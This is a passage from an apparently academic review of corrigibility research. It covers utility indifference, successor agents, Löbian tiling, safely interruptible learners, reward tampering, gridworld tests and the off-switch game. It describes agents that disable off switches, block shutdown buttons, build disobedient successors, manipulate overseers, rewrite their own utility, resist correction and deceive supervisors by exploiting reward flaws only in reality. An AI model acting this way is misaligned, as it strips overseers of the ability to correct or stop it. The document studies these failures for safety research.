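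Soares and colleagues reject penalising deception (as they reject making the agent uncertain about its utility function), because the penalty leaves the motive in place. They compare it to fitting a cooling element in a toaster that burns the bread. The penalty gives the agent a reason to look for ways of misleading people that the designers' definition of deception doesn't cover. For example, if the designers subtract 5 from a robot's utility for every false statement, a robot that silently serves tea loses nothing. They think it unwise to run code that searches for such loopholes, even if the search will probably fail.

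Informal requirement 2 covers more than this argument does. If people press the shutdown button whenever they see spilled coffee, the plain robot has a reason to cover the stain with a rug. To do that, it needs a model of what people see and do, but not a model of itself.

### What an agent must know about successors

An agent can't reliably build only obedient successors unless it can tell which designs are obedient. For the trolley that carries cups upstairs, the robot can write software that checks the shutdown button before every movement, or a slightly simpler version without the check. To choose the first version because it is obedient, the robot needs a variable for whether the software includes the check. It also has to predict that, after a press, the trolley with the check will halt and the one without it will keep rolling. Finally, its utility function has to depend on that difference.

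A robot can meet some of these demands without the others. It might store both programs in full without knowing what either will do. Or it might predict perfectly which trolley will halt, but assign utility only to delivering cups.

A robot can satisfy formal desideratum 4 without any of this knowledge. One that never builds anything satisfies it, but violates desideratum 5 whenever building a trolley would result in more coffee. A robot also satisfies desideratum 4 if its designers supply it with only obedient software and have foreseen everything it might build.

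Suppose a robot builds a trolley as its successor. Knowing how the trolley works is hardly self-knowledge in the everyday sense, since the robot could know as much about the office lift. Knowledge of a successor overlaps with self-knowledge when the successor is a modified version of the robot or runs the same planning software, because a model of the successor's design is then also a model of the robot.

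### The construction machinery

Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent starting a construction project. It will write the software for the heavy machinery, and it can make the machinery halt safely when the shutdown button is pressed. Under U_S, the agent receives a heavy penalty if the machinery keeps running after somebody presses the button.

Suppose obedient software takes slightly longer to write, so normal utility is 99.9 with obedient software and 100 with disobedient software. Under U_S, a clean shutdown is worth 0, and a shutdown that leaves the machinery running is worth −1,000,000. As before, the correcting term f is the expected normal utility if the button is not pressed minus the expected shutdown utility if it is.

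| | Obedient software | Disobedient software |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000,000 |
| Correcting term (f) | 99.9 | 1,000,100 |
| Total after a press | 99.9 | 100 |

The disobedient software is worth 100 whether or not anyone presses the button, and the obedient software is worth 99.9, so the agent writes the disobedient software no matter how likely a press is.

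In general, the agent ranks its first actions only by their expected normal utility given that the shutdown button is not pressed (Theorem 4). It therefore prefers an action that is even slightly better on that measure, however much lower that action's expected shutdown utility is after a press (Theorem 6).

To work out f for the disobedient software, someone has to predict that the machinery will keep running after a press and that this will cause a loss of 1,000,000. The agent can know all of this and still have no motive to act on it, because f compensates for the whole loss. If we delete its knowledge of how the machinery responds to the button, it still compares 100 with 99.9 and makes the same choice. By the removal test, then, utility indifference doesn't depend on representing successors, but only because it makes that knowledge irrelevant to the agent's choice.

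Without the correcting term, the agent would have a motive to choose the obedient software. If the chance of a press is 1%, the obedient software is worth 0.99 × 99.9 + 0.01 × 0 = 98.9, and the disobedient software is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000,000 = −9,901. But the agent would also lose 99.9 if somebody pressed the button, so it would have a reason to prevent a press.

Designers might compensate the agent for the normal utility it loses when the button is pressed, but not for damage done by its machines. The obedient software would then be worth 99.9 with or without a press, and the disobedient software would be worth 100 without one and −999,900 with one. That works until the agent finds a way to block the button that loses little utility. If taping the button loses 0.05, disobedient software with a taped button is worth 99.95, so the agent chooses that combination. This seems to be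 the kind of difficulty Soares and colleagues have in mind when they call the compensation for lost shutdown utility fairly central to the technique.

### The price of obedience

Soares and colleagues trace the fault to a conflict between formal desiderata 4 and 5. On a strict reading of desideratum 5, the agent must act exactly like a U_N-maximiser until somebody presses the button. A U_N-maximiser writes the disobedient software, because that yields 100 rather than 99.9, but desideratum 4 calls for the obedient software. No utility function can satisfy both if obedience reduces U_N, so the word "otherwise" in desideratum 5 must allow some loss of U_N. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should devote to preserving its shutdown behaviour, and leave the question open.

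The 2015 desiderata rule out preserving shutdown "at all costs", since an agent with that instruction might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shutdown button is pressed and a 1% chance that a bug in the obedient software would keep the machinery running afterward. If that failure means a loss of 1,000,000, the expected loss is 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 100. Each check uses resources worth 0.1 and halves the chance of a bug. The first check reduces the expected loss by 50, the ninth by about 0.2, and the tenth by slightly less than 0.1. An agent that weighs each check's benefit against the resources it uses would stop after nine, but an agent that must preserve shutdown at all costs would never stop, because another check always reduces the chance of a bug a little.

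The answer of nine depends on the figure of 1,000,000. The designers have to choose this figure, and it determines how much the agent will give up to obey.

### Caring about goals it doesn't have yet

Armstrong argues in *Corrigibility thoughts I* that this loss can't be zero, and that it applies to more than machines. He imagines an AI that makes paperclips, which its operators may later change into one that makes staples. It can buy shares in a paperclip company that it may never sell, or shares that it can later swap for shares in a staple company. It can also hand its investments to a subagent that either cares only about paperclips permanently or is corrigible and can switch to staples. The choice of shares is equivalent to the choice of subagent. He concludes that informal requirement 4 has to cover the agent's flexibility in its own later decisions as well as its subagents.

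Flexibility alone isn't enough either. Armstrong adds an option that earns slightly more from paperclips but destroys the staple company and most of the rest of the world. In his example, keeping both companies available is worth 100 in paperclips if the AI keeps its goal and 100 in staples if the operators change it. The destructive option is worth 101 in paperclips and −1,000,000 in staples. A destructive option can even leave the AI more room to choose later, because the staple score can end at either −1,000,000 or −999,000. An AI that cares only about paperclips and flexibility could take that option even though its operators are almost certain to switch it to staples.

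Armstrong concludes that the AI must, from the start, value every goal it might later receive at least a little, unless we accept that giving it extra options can make things worse. He warns that some of the results are formal but the boundaries of the model are very unclear. A commenter adds that caring a little about a goal, such as making staples, can also mean having a small probability of caring about it a lot.

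The weight the AI must give staples to avoid the destructive option depends on how much that option harms them. If the AI maximises paperclips plus *w* times staples, the destructive option is worth 101 − 1,000,000*w*, which falls below 100 when *w* exceeds one millionth. If the harm to staples were only 10, *w* would have to exceed a tenth. At that weight the AI would often give up paperclips for staples before anyone had changed its goal. Any positive weight, however small, also violates the strict reading of desideratum 5.

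None of this requires the AI to represent staples as a goal it might one day have. The plain robot can maximise coffees plus a hundredth of the number of teas, with the teas as just another term in its utility function. But its designers need to list the goals they might install. If they can't, the robot has to predict what they will want. It could treat that as a fact about them, much like the owner's taste in drinks.

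### Where indifference is enough

An indifferent agent may still keep its off switch if removing it isn't worth the trouble. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how fragile this is. In its game, an AI learns what a human values from the human's instructions, but there is a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error in the AI's reward function. An independent coin toss determines what the human values. The error does harm in 5% of games, and the human loses 50 in each of them. This lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the maximum win of 2. With a reliable shutdown command, the human can instead win 0.9 on average.

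Carey hard-codes the AI to obey the command wherever it can receive it, and applies a simple form of indifference in which shutting down gives the AI whatever reward it would have expected from that point on. The AI can also take a route on which it never receives the command. If that route reduces its reward by a trivial amount, the AI does not take it, and the human can shut it down. If the route increases its reward by a trivial amount, perhaps because the AI can reuse the button's parts, the AI takes it, and no strategy gives the human a positive average reward.

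Carey notes that the same game describes an AI that can remove the actuators it would use to shut down, so this form of indifference also fails to preserve shutdown in subagents. The payoffs are identical under both descriptions, but the AI needs a different model for each. It can take the detour with only a map, but to remove an actuator it has to represent part of its own hardware. A causal fact such as "without this relay, coffee still arrives after a press" would be enough for that.

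Carey also considers making the payoffs exactly equal on every route. The AI then has no preference between keeping the button and avoiding it, and its choice is often undefined. If it broke ties by asking the human, it would ask wherever shutdown was possible, which defeats the purpose of an autonomous system. He leaves the problem unsolved, but he wants a value-learning agent to have some small incentive to keep its shutdown module, an incentive that the agent in Theorem 6 lacks.

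Carey and Everitt state more exactly when indifference is enough. In their model, the AI makes a decision, a human may then request shutdown, and the AI makes a second decision. A variable S records whether the AI and all its subagents have shut down. A shutdown-instructable agent meets three conditions:

- It always shuts down when the human requests it.
- It ensures that the human is *vigilant*, meaning that the human requests shutdown whenever letting the AI continue would be worse in expectation.
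- It is *cautious*, meaning that shutting it down would not leave the human worse off than a neutral baseline.

Their Proposition 16 lists four assumptions under which utility indifference yields a weak form of this, in which the AI obeys every request that actually arises. Every first decision that maximises normal reward, given no request, must leave the human vigilant. After any such decision, the AI must still have some way to shut down everything it has built. Both instructions must stay possible whatever the AI does. Shutdown must also be harmless on average under every policy.

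The second assumption rules out the successor problem. In the construction example, the agent maximises normal reward at its first decision by writing disobedient software, and nothing it does afterwards will stop the machinery, so the proposition doesn't apply. The proof heavily penalises disobedience, which makes the agent obey at its second decision if it still can. The penalty can't influence the first decision, because the correcting term cancels it.

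Carey and Everitt also examine *causal indifference*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The agent scores each policy as if an outside intervention had set the human's instruction to "continue", scores it again as if the instruction were "shut down", and adds the two scores, so it ignores its own influence on which instruction the human gives. In the construction example, obedient software scores 99.9 + 0 = 99.9 and disobedient software scores 100 − 1,000,000 = −999,900, so the agent writes the obedient software. Proposition 17 assumes only that some obedient policy exists, rather than that every tempting first decision leaves shutdown possible. It also requires an assumption about vigilance and caution.

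The removal test gives a different result here. If we delete the variable for how the machinery responds to a press, both designs score the same on shutdown, and the agent picks the disobedient one for the extra 0.1. Causal indifference therefore depends on representing successors. It also fails the strict reading of desideratum 5, because the agent gives up 0.1 of normal utility. The proof needs a large enough penalty for disobedience, so the problem of endless checking could return if designers set the penalty very high.

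Neither form of indifference guarantees informal requirement 2. In one of Carey and Everitt's counterexamples, manipulating the human happens to increase the AI's normal reward, so both kinds of agent do it. The human then sometimes fails to request a shutdown that they would prefer. With utility indifference, the human gets −1/4 on average, compared with 0 if they had shut the AI down. The human's lost vigilance is a side effect of the manipulation, since the AI gains nothing from avoiding shutdown as such. Designs from 2019 onwards try other ways of covering successors.

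### Trusting an agent one can't predict

So far the agent has known exactly how each design responds to a press. That is reasonable for a trolley, because the robot can press the button and watch, but less reasonable for a successor more capable than the robot. Someone who writes a program that plays chess better than they do cannot predict its moves, because if they could, they could play equally well. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, applies this to agents that build other agents. The builder has to approve a design without knowing exactly what the successor will sense, what state it will be in or what it will do.

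The builder's confidence then has to come from the design. LessWrong's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they could tell from how it searched through possible games that it was trying to win. Researchers call this kind of reasoning *Vingean reflection*, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

The robot can't list what a clever trolley will do at each moment, so its prediction has to be a general claim, such as "whatever the trolley senses, it halts if somebody has pressed the button". A hundred successful tests don't establish this, because the trolley might behave differently outside the tests. Software that checks the button before every movement is better evidence, if the robot understands the software.

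Informal requirement 4 is recursive. If the trolley can build machines, the robot must establish that those machines, and any machines they build, will halt. An agent that passes on its properties in this way is said to *tile*, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

Self-reference arises when the successor reasons in the same way as its maker. In LessWrong's account of *tiling agents*, an agent trusts later agents that use the same logical axioms when it can formally prove that whatever they conclude will be true. Suppose the robot acts only when a formal system T proves that an action is safe, and it wants to switch on a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because it doesn't know what they will be. Instead, it has to prove, inside T, that every action T proves safe is in fact safe.

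Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, blocks this. If T proves "if T proves P, then P", T also proves P. So if the robot could prove the general claim it needs, T would prove that every action is safe, including the dangerous ones. This difficulty, the *Löbian obstacle*, arises even if the successor is an exact copy. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Weaver points out that the agent can't even affirm that its own reasoning before the modification is sound. It could approve a particular action, but it can't approve in advance every judgement that the successor might make.

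*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the obstacle also arises in several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which become inconsistent when they include sentences that refer to themselves. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem. Weaver describes earlier constructions in which each agent in an endless sequence can justify switching on the next, while every agent's power of proof stays at or above a set level.

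Trust without proof can also fail. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the *procrastination paradox*, in which an agent that trusts its future selves for no reason puts a task off forever because it can always do the task later. For example, a robot with a frayed shutdown cable could leave the repair to its future self every day and never make it.

An agent's future self is also a successor, even if its code never changes. LessWrong's *Vingean reflection* gives the example of a chess player that models itself. The player wouldn't keep thinking if it expected its further thoughts to aim at losing, but it can't predict what those thoughts will be.

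*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) takes up Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. It studies agents that follow *updateless decision theory*, which recommends the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to before its current observation. An agent using one version of the theory chooses a complete policy in a single calculation. If only its outward behaviour affects its utility (a fairness assumption), this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself (Theorem 1). But Demski et al. find the result unsatisfying because the agent does no significant reasoning about other versions of itself. It resembles the plain robot, which settles on a complete rule at the outset and assumes that it will follow that rule.

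A capable agent can't work out every future choice in advance. In the other version of the theory, the agent chooses one action at a time, and the proof (Theorem 3) needs the explicit assumption that the agent is certain its later actions will be the output of its own decision rule. It needn't know which actions those will be.

Suppose the robot can commit today to a route for tomorrow, but hasn't had time to work out which of two routes will bring coffee. Committing to either one is worth 5 on average. If the robot knows that tomorrow it will do the calculation and take the right route, leaving the choice open is worth 10. If we delete the variable for how it will choose, it may as well treat that choice as random, and leaving it open is worth 5. Without that representation of itself, the robot has no reason to prefer its own later judgement to a fixed rule.

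The proof also assumes the agent can form expectations about its own expectations. Demski and colleagues list this as a weakness, along with the assumption that the agent can judge how good its later choice will be as accurately as if it already knew what it would choose. They compare the second assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They describe their results, which cover only very restricted self-modifications, as mathematical sketches.

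Demski and colleagues also connect tiling with corrigibility, which they describe as an AI trusting humans enough to let them modify it. But trust in their sense depends on the agent's preferences, since an agent trusts a successor if it doesn't prefer to change that successor. The agent in Theorem 6 could prove that its disobedient machinery would do exactly what the software specified, and it would then trust the machinery completely and switch it on. Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, places Vingean reflection under reliable agent designs and covers error-tolerant designs, including corrigible ones, in a separate section.

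## Agents that do not foresee changes to themselves, 2016 to 2021

The coffee robot barricades its door only if it predicts how the technician's edit will change its behavior. Between 2016 and 2021, several researchers worked out how an agent can plan or learn without predicting changes to itself, and what else it fails to do as a result.

### Three ways to value a self-modification

In the model that Everitt and colleagues use, every action has two parts. One part acts on the world, for example by sending the robot to the kitchen, and the other determines what the agent will be like at the next step. Under *policy modification*, the agent picks its next policy directly. Under *utility modification*, it picks its next utility function, and the later agent then plans for the new goal. The agent can make any such change at any time. No real machine has that much freedom, but if an agent with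 this freedom leaves its goal alone, an agent with less should too.

They define three ways to value an action *a* after a history *h*:

- **Hedonistic:** Q(h, a) = E[u_next(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- **Ignorant:** Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]
- **Realistic:** Q(h, a) = E[u_now(h′) + γ · V(h′, π_next)]

Here h′ is the history after the agent acts and sees the result, V is the value of everything that follows, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later utility count for less. The agent has the utility function u_now and the policy π while planning, and its action would leave it with u_next and π_next.

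A hedonistic agent scores the future with whatever utility function it will have by then. An ignorant agent scores the future with its current utility function and assumes it will keep following its current policy. A realistic agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts its later actions from the policy it will actually have then.

Suppose the coffee robot has four working days left and the kitchen has milk on half of them, so it expects to deliver two coffees. It could run a script that rewrites its utility function to score 1 every day, whatever happens. With that function, it would never leave its charging station. Ignoring the discount γ, the three robots value their options as follows:

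| Robot | Leave the function alone | Run the script |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 2 | **4** |
| Ignorant | 2 | 2 |
| Realistic | **2** | 0 |

A hedonistic agent does best by giving itself a utility function that always returns the maximum (Theorem 14). Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess program that submits its moves as text. Its designer wants it to look for good moves, but it finds a bug and uses it to submit a command that sets its own utility to 1 in every situation. After that, its only task is to stop anyone from changing the function back. In the worst case, such an agent cares only about surviving and could be hard to stop. In milder cases, it doesn't care whether anyone shuts it down. Everitt and colleagues leave open which conditions lead to which result.

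An ignorant agent assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in a self-modification (Theorem 15). It neither seeks nor avoids such changes, so it might wreck its own circuits by accident.

If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is just as good by its original utility function, at least in the situations it reaches (Theorem 16). Hibbard had already shown that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true of ignorant agents, whereas Theorem 16 covers every optimal policy. A realistic chess program would leave its utility function alone, because a version that scored every position as perfect would win fewer games. It might still tamper with the software that reports its wins, which the theorem doesn't cover.

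The same property makes the realistic agent incorrigible. If its initial utility function is wrong, the agent will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If its utility function is supposed to change as it learns, it will have an incentive to become an agent that doesn't learn. It may also remove any routine that makes it try random actions to explore, because these actions usually lower its expected utility.

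### Knowing about a change without planning for it

Deleting the variable for the realistic robot's later choices turns it into an ignorant robot, which values the script at 2 instead of 0.

But Everitt and colleagues remark that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still optimise the ignorant value function. Such a robot would know that the technician was coming on Monday night, and could correctly tell its owner that it would bring tea on Tuesday. However, its planner would fill in its later actions from its present policy, so it would evaluate Monday's options as if it were going to fetch coffee all week, and would leave the door open.

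This weakens the case for expecting capable agents to protect their goals. Even if such agents study themselves, as Omohundro expected, what they learn affects their choices only if their planners use it, and some later planning models are designed to leave out the agent.

This makes the robot's plans worse. On Monday it might order a week's supply of coffee beans, even though it knows it will be serving tea from Tuesday. As with effective disbelief, it acts on a prediction it doesn't believe.

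### Changes to the reward function

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) turned this distinction into a design choice for *reinforcement learning* agents, which try actions, receive numbers called rewards, and aim for the largest total. A program called the reward function computes the rewards, and users may update it while the agent is running.

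The main example is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1.

An agent that simply maximises the rewards it will receive sets both payments to +1 and collects everything. The alternative, which Everitt, Hutter and colleagues credit to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to judge the future by the current reward function. This leaves open how the agent predicts its later actions:

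- A *TI-considering* agent predicts that a correction would make it collect diamonds. It therefore walks around the user and collects rocks. This is the realistic agent under a new name.
- A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it would go on collecting rocks whatever happened. Its direct path crosses the user's square, so the user corrects it and it collects diamonds.

Time inconsistency (TI) can arise when an agent's reward function changes. For example, the agent may push rocks into the goal area and later push them out to make room for diamonds.

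A TI-ignoring agent has no reason to influence its reward function if the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and the reward for a situation does not depend on which reward function is installed at the time (Claim 3). The first condition fails if, for example, an agent can change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. Suppose a café gives free milk to any robot whose reward-function file mentions tea. A TI-ignoring coffee robot assumes it will keep fetching coffee whatever the file contains, so it edits the file to get the milk and then starts bringing tea instead.

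Everitt, Hutter and colleagues don't think either type is always better. A TI-considering agent protects its reward function from accidents, while a TI-ignoring agent lets the user change it. The TI-ignoring agent can also be simpler, because it doesn't have to work out how a new reward function would change its later policy.

The same choice arises for changes to an agent's beliefs. A robot that gets rewards for camera images of coffee cups could tape a photo of a cup over its lens. Hibbard proposes basing the reward on what the agent believes, because a robot that has taped up a photo knows that no coffee has arrived. But a software update could then change the reward. Suppose the old software stores a 90% belief that the coffee has arrived as (0.9, 0.1), and the new software stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). The old reward function would treat the new values as a 10% belief. A robot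 that takes this into account may resist the update (Claim 8), while a robot that ignores it has no reason to (Claim 9).

To plan for such a reward, the robot has to predict what it will believe after each action. It can do this by running its ordinary belief update on imagined observations, so even a reward that refers to the robot's beliefs arguably doesn't require a separate variable for them.

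### Learners with no model of themselves

Many reinforcement learners have no world model. They keep a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, and update it as they receive rewards. Everitt and colleagues don't count these updates as self-modification, because a single fixed rule still determines the next action from the whole history.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong studied whether such learners come to avoid interruptions. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), described their work as a new approach to corrigibility. The paper's example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. The interruptions make outdoor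 work less rewarding, which gives the robot a reason to stay indoors.

The design first treats an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy. The person makes the robot follow another policy, such as "stand still", and the robot's data looks as if the robot chose to stop. The plain coffee robot resisted a button that cut power to its wheels but accepted one that replaced its policy, and this design relies on that difference.

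The second step is to choose a suitable learning rule. Suppose the learner takes action *a* in situation *s*, receives reward *r* and arrives in situation s′. It then moves its old estimate, Q(s, a), part of the way towards a target. Two standard rules use different targets:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′
- **Sarsa:** r + γ · Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the learner actually takes next

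Suppose the coffee robot can take a short corridor past the manager's office for a reward of 10, or a longer route for a reward of 8. The manager interrupts 30% of the trips through the corridor and makes the robot stop, for a reward of 0. Q-learning estimates the corridor's value from the best action available there, so its estimate settles at 10 and the robot keeps using the corridor. Sarsa estimates it from what actually happens next, so its estimate settles at 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, and the robot switches to the longer route. If the robot could lock the manager's door, and doing so reduced its reward by 1, Sarsa would learn to do that instead, because an uninterrupted trip through the corridor would then be worth 9.

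Sarsa needs only a small change. When somebody interrupts the learner, *Safe-Sarsa* ignores the forced action and uses one drawn from the learner's own policy. In the corridor, that policy is to keep going, so the estimate rises to 10. Although the definition refers to the learner's own policy, the program doesn't need a variable that represents it and only has to run its usual action-selection routine one extra time.

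Orseau and Armstrong call a learner *safely interruptible* if, despite interruptions during learning, it eventually chooses the actions that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. They prove that Q-learning (Theorem 14) and Safe-Sarsa (Theorem 17) have this property and that ordinary Sarsa does not (Theorem 15). The proof for ordinary Sarsa uses a small world in which staying where nobody can interrupt is worth 1.8. The alternative is worth 2 without interruptions but at most 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time, so Sarsa learns to stay where it can't be interrupted.

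The positive results assume a finite number of situations, each reachable from every other, bounded rewards, and learning steps that shrink at a suitable rate. They also assume that the learner tries every action in every situation infinitely often, while choosing actions at random less and less often.

This last condition means the button can't always work, because if the manager stopped every trip, the robot would never learn what happens when it keeps going. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, an interruption takes effect with probability 1 − 1/√n, where n is the number of times the robot has been in that situation. The button works 90% of the time on the hundredth visit and 99% on the ten-thousandth. It is least reliable on early visits, when the robot has learned little and may be more likely to need interrupting.

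Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic world a computer could simulate (their Theorem 18). They offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down. But they assume throughout that the designers have written the right reward function, so their results concern pausing an agent rather than correcting its goal. They also leave open whether *policy search*, which looks directly for policies that earn high rewards, can be made safely interruptible.

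### Tests on small grids

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) includes an interruption test in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach a goal. One square on the way has a 50% chance of stopping the agent for the rest of the episode, unless the agent first presses a button that disables the off switch. According to *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021), Leike and colleagues found that Sarsa took such interference into account and Q-learning ignored it. They hypothesized that Sarsa differs because it is *on-policy*, meaning that it learns the value of the policy it is following.

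Langlois and Everitt tested this in a more general model, in which the action an agent carries out may differ from the one its policy selects. They compared Q-learning, ordinary Sarsa, a version of Sarsa that works like Safe-Sarsa, and an *evolution strategy*, a form of policy search that tries variations of a whole policy and favours those that receive more reward.

They also used a second grid from the 2017 paper, in which a bottle of whisky lies on the way to the goal. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards a random action replaces the agent's chosen action 90% of the time. In their smaller version of the grid, the random actions tend to lead away from the goal.

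| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Safe-Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

The final policies agreed in all ten runs in the appendix, although Safe-Sarsa sometimes switched between strategies during training on the off-switch grid. Safe-Sarsa is also on-policy, so being on-policy doesn't explain why ordinary Sarsa disables the switch.

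None of the algorithms did well on both grids, because each treats the off switch and the whisky the same way. The designers can separate the two cases by recording the action the agent chose before the whisky interfered. The whisky's effects then count as part of the world, and Q-learning learns to avoid drinking it. The designers have to draw this distinction because the learner doesn't represent it.

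A third test added a supervisor. The agent chooses to work in a simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it gets the other one. In either place, it can complete its task or exploit a flaw in the reward function. In the simulation, completing the task earns 0 and exploiting the flaw earns 1. In reality, they earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3.

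| Algorithm | Chooses | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Ordinary Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

The averages follow from the rewards and the 10% chance. Each algorithm reached the same policy in all 100 runs. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Safe-Sarsa arguably the most desirable, even though they receive the least reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

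The paper describes the evolution strategy's result as a kind of treacherous turn, because the agent behaves well in the simulation and exploits the flaw in reality. The 2015 argument for such behaviour depended on the agent being able to predict how its programmers would change it. This agent makes no predictions, and its policy is a table of numbers that the search selected because it earned more reward. So an agent can behave deceptively without any self-representation if its training rewards deceptive behaviour. The removal test does not detect this because it examines only the agent's world model.

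These experiments used simple learners in tiny worlds, so they are weak evidence about large neural networks. More recently, *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) proposed modifying an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates. The conference version reports corrigible behaviour in gridworlds and in language models given the goal in their prompts.

### Measuring corrigibility from the outside

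People can change an agent's policy whether or not the agent represents it. Turner, in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021), builds a measure of corrigibility on this fact:

Corrigibility = max I(π_H ; π_AI,n)

Here π_H is the human's policy now and π_AI,n is the AI's policy at a later time n. Their *mutual information*, I, is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The calculation takes the AI's current policy and situation as given. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the policies the human could think of following.

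Suppose the coffee robot's owner can install any of four programs by typing a command. Her choice can then give the robot any of four policies, so the score is 2 bits. If the robot blocks two of the programs, the score falls to 1 bit. If it unplugs the keyboard, or manipulates her into installing the coffee program regardless of what she had planned, the score is 0.

The measure doesn't depend on what the robot represents. The rule for how actions change policies is part of the environment, and Turner doesn't assume that either party is trying to maximise anything. But a high score doesn't guarantee good behaviour. A robot that always installed the opposite of what its owner asked for could also score 2 bits, because her choice would still determine its policy. An AI could even score highly if it killed the human just before carrying out the requested change. Turner presents the measure as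 quantifying one aspect of corrigibility, and thinks it would be unsafe for a capable AI to maximise it.

The measure grew out of an earlier example in which an agent ends up in one of three states, A, B or C. At the start, the agent can disable correction and then go to any of the three. If it does not, a human gives it a policy that leads to A. Turner avoids the difficulties of self-modelling by having the agent treat the correction as a fact about the world, so that after a correction its actions lead to A.

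An agent that plans with this fact strictly prefers to allow the correction only if A is already its favourite state. For any three rewards, this holds for at most a third of the ways to assign them to the states. An agent that cares only about its final state also cannot strictly prefer correction towards each of A, B and C, because each would have to be its favourite. An agent that plans without this fact would expect to reach its favourite state whether or not it disabled correction, so it would have no reason to disable it.

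### No reason to stay correctable

An agent that ignores changes to itself has no reason to protect its overseers' ability to correct it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the TI-ignoring agent received its correction only because the user stood in its path. If the user had stood in a far corner, the agent would have gone straight to the rocks.

Like the indifferent robot, the Q-learning robot has no reason to repair a broken button, because it values the corridor at 10 whether or not the manager's button works. It doesn't prepare for interruptions either. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that people interrupt for an hour every night at 2 a.m. They would like it to arrange its work so that the pause does little harm, but an agent that acts as if no interruption will come has no reason to do so. They suggest getting it to plan for the pause may require a completely different solution.

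An ignorant agent also has no reason to create only corrigible successors. The coffee robot wouldn't resist a change to its own policy, but it would still build the disobedient trolley if that resulted in more coffee.

An ignorant agent also has no reason to remain ignorant. Theorem 15 of Everitt and colleagues applies to any change of policy, so the agent values switching to a realistic planner's policy the same as keeping its own. It could become an agent that resists correction, either by accident or because the new software included an unrelated improvement, such as a faster route to the kitchen.

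Everitt, Hutter and colleagues suggest combining this approach with uncertainty about the reward function the user intends. In the grid, an agent with this uncertainty goes to the user as soon as possible, because it expects to learn what to collect. But it could also interrogate the user by force to get information, and it might ignore a correction that it considered uninformative. They propose that the agent should learn from the user but ignore the possibility of changes to the learning process itself. If the agent starts dismissing valid corrections, the user can then replace the learning process without resistance. Until then, the agent seeks correction because it is uncertain about what the user wants.

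## The off-switch game and what the robot is uncertain about, 2016 to 2017

Utility indifference removes the coffee robot's reason to resist a button press, but gives it no reason to want the button to work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) looks for a design that gives the robot such a reason. The robot in the paper doesn't know how much a human would like what it is about to do, and it treats her use of the off switch as evidence about this.

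### The game

The robot moves first and has three options:

- *a*: act at once and bypass the human, for instance by disabling the off switch
- *w(a)*: tell the human that it would like to do *a*, and wait
- *s*: switch itself off

If the robot waits, the human either presses the off switch or lets it go ahead, in which case it does *a*. The action is worth U_a to her, and a robot that is off is worth 0. The robot's payoff always equals hers:

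| Robot's move | Human presses | Human doesn't press |
|---|---|---|
| w(a) | 0 | U_a |
| a | U_a | U_a |
| s | 0 | 0 |

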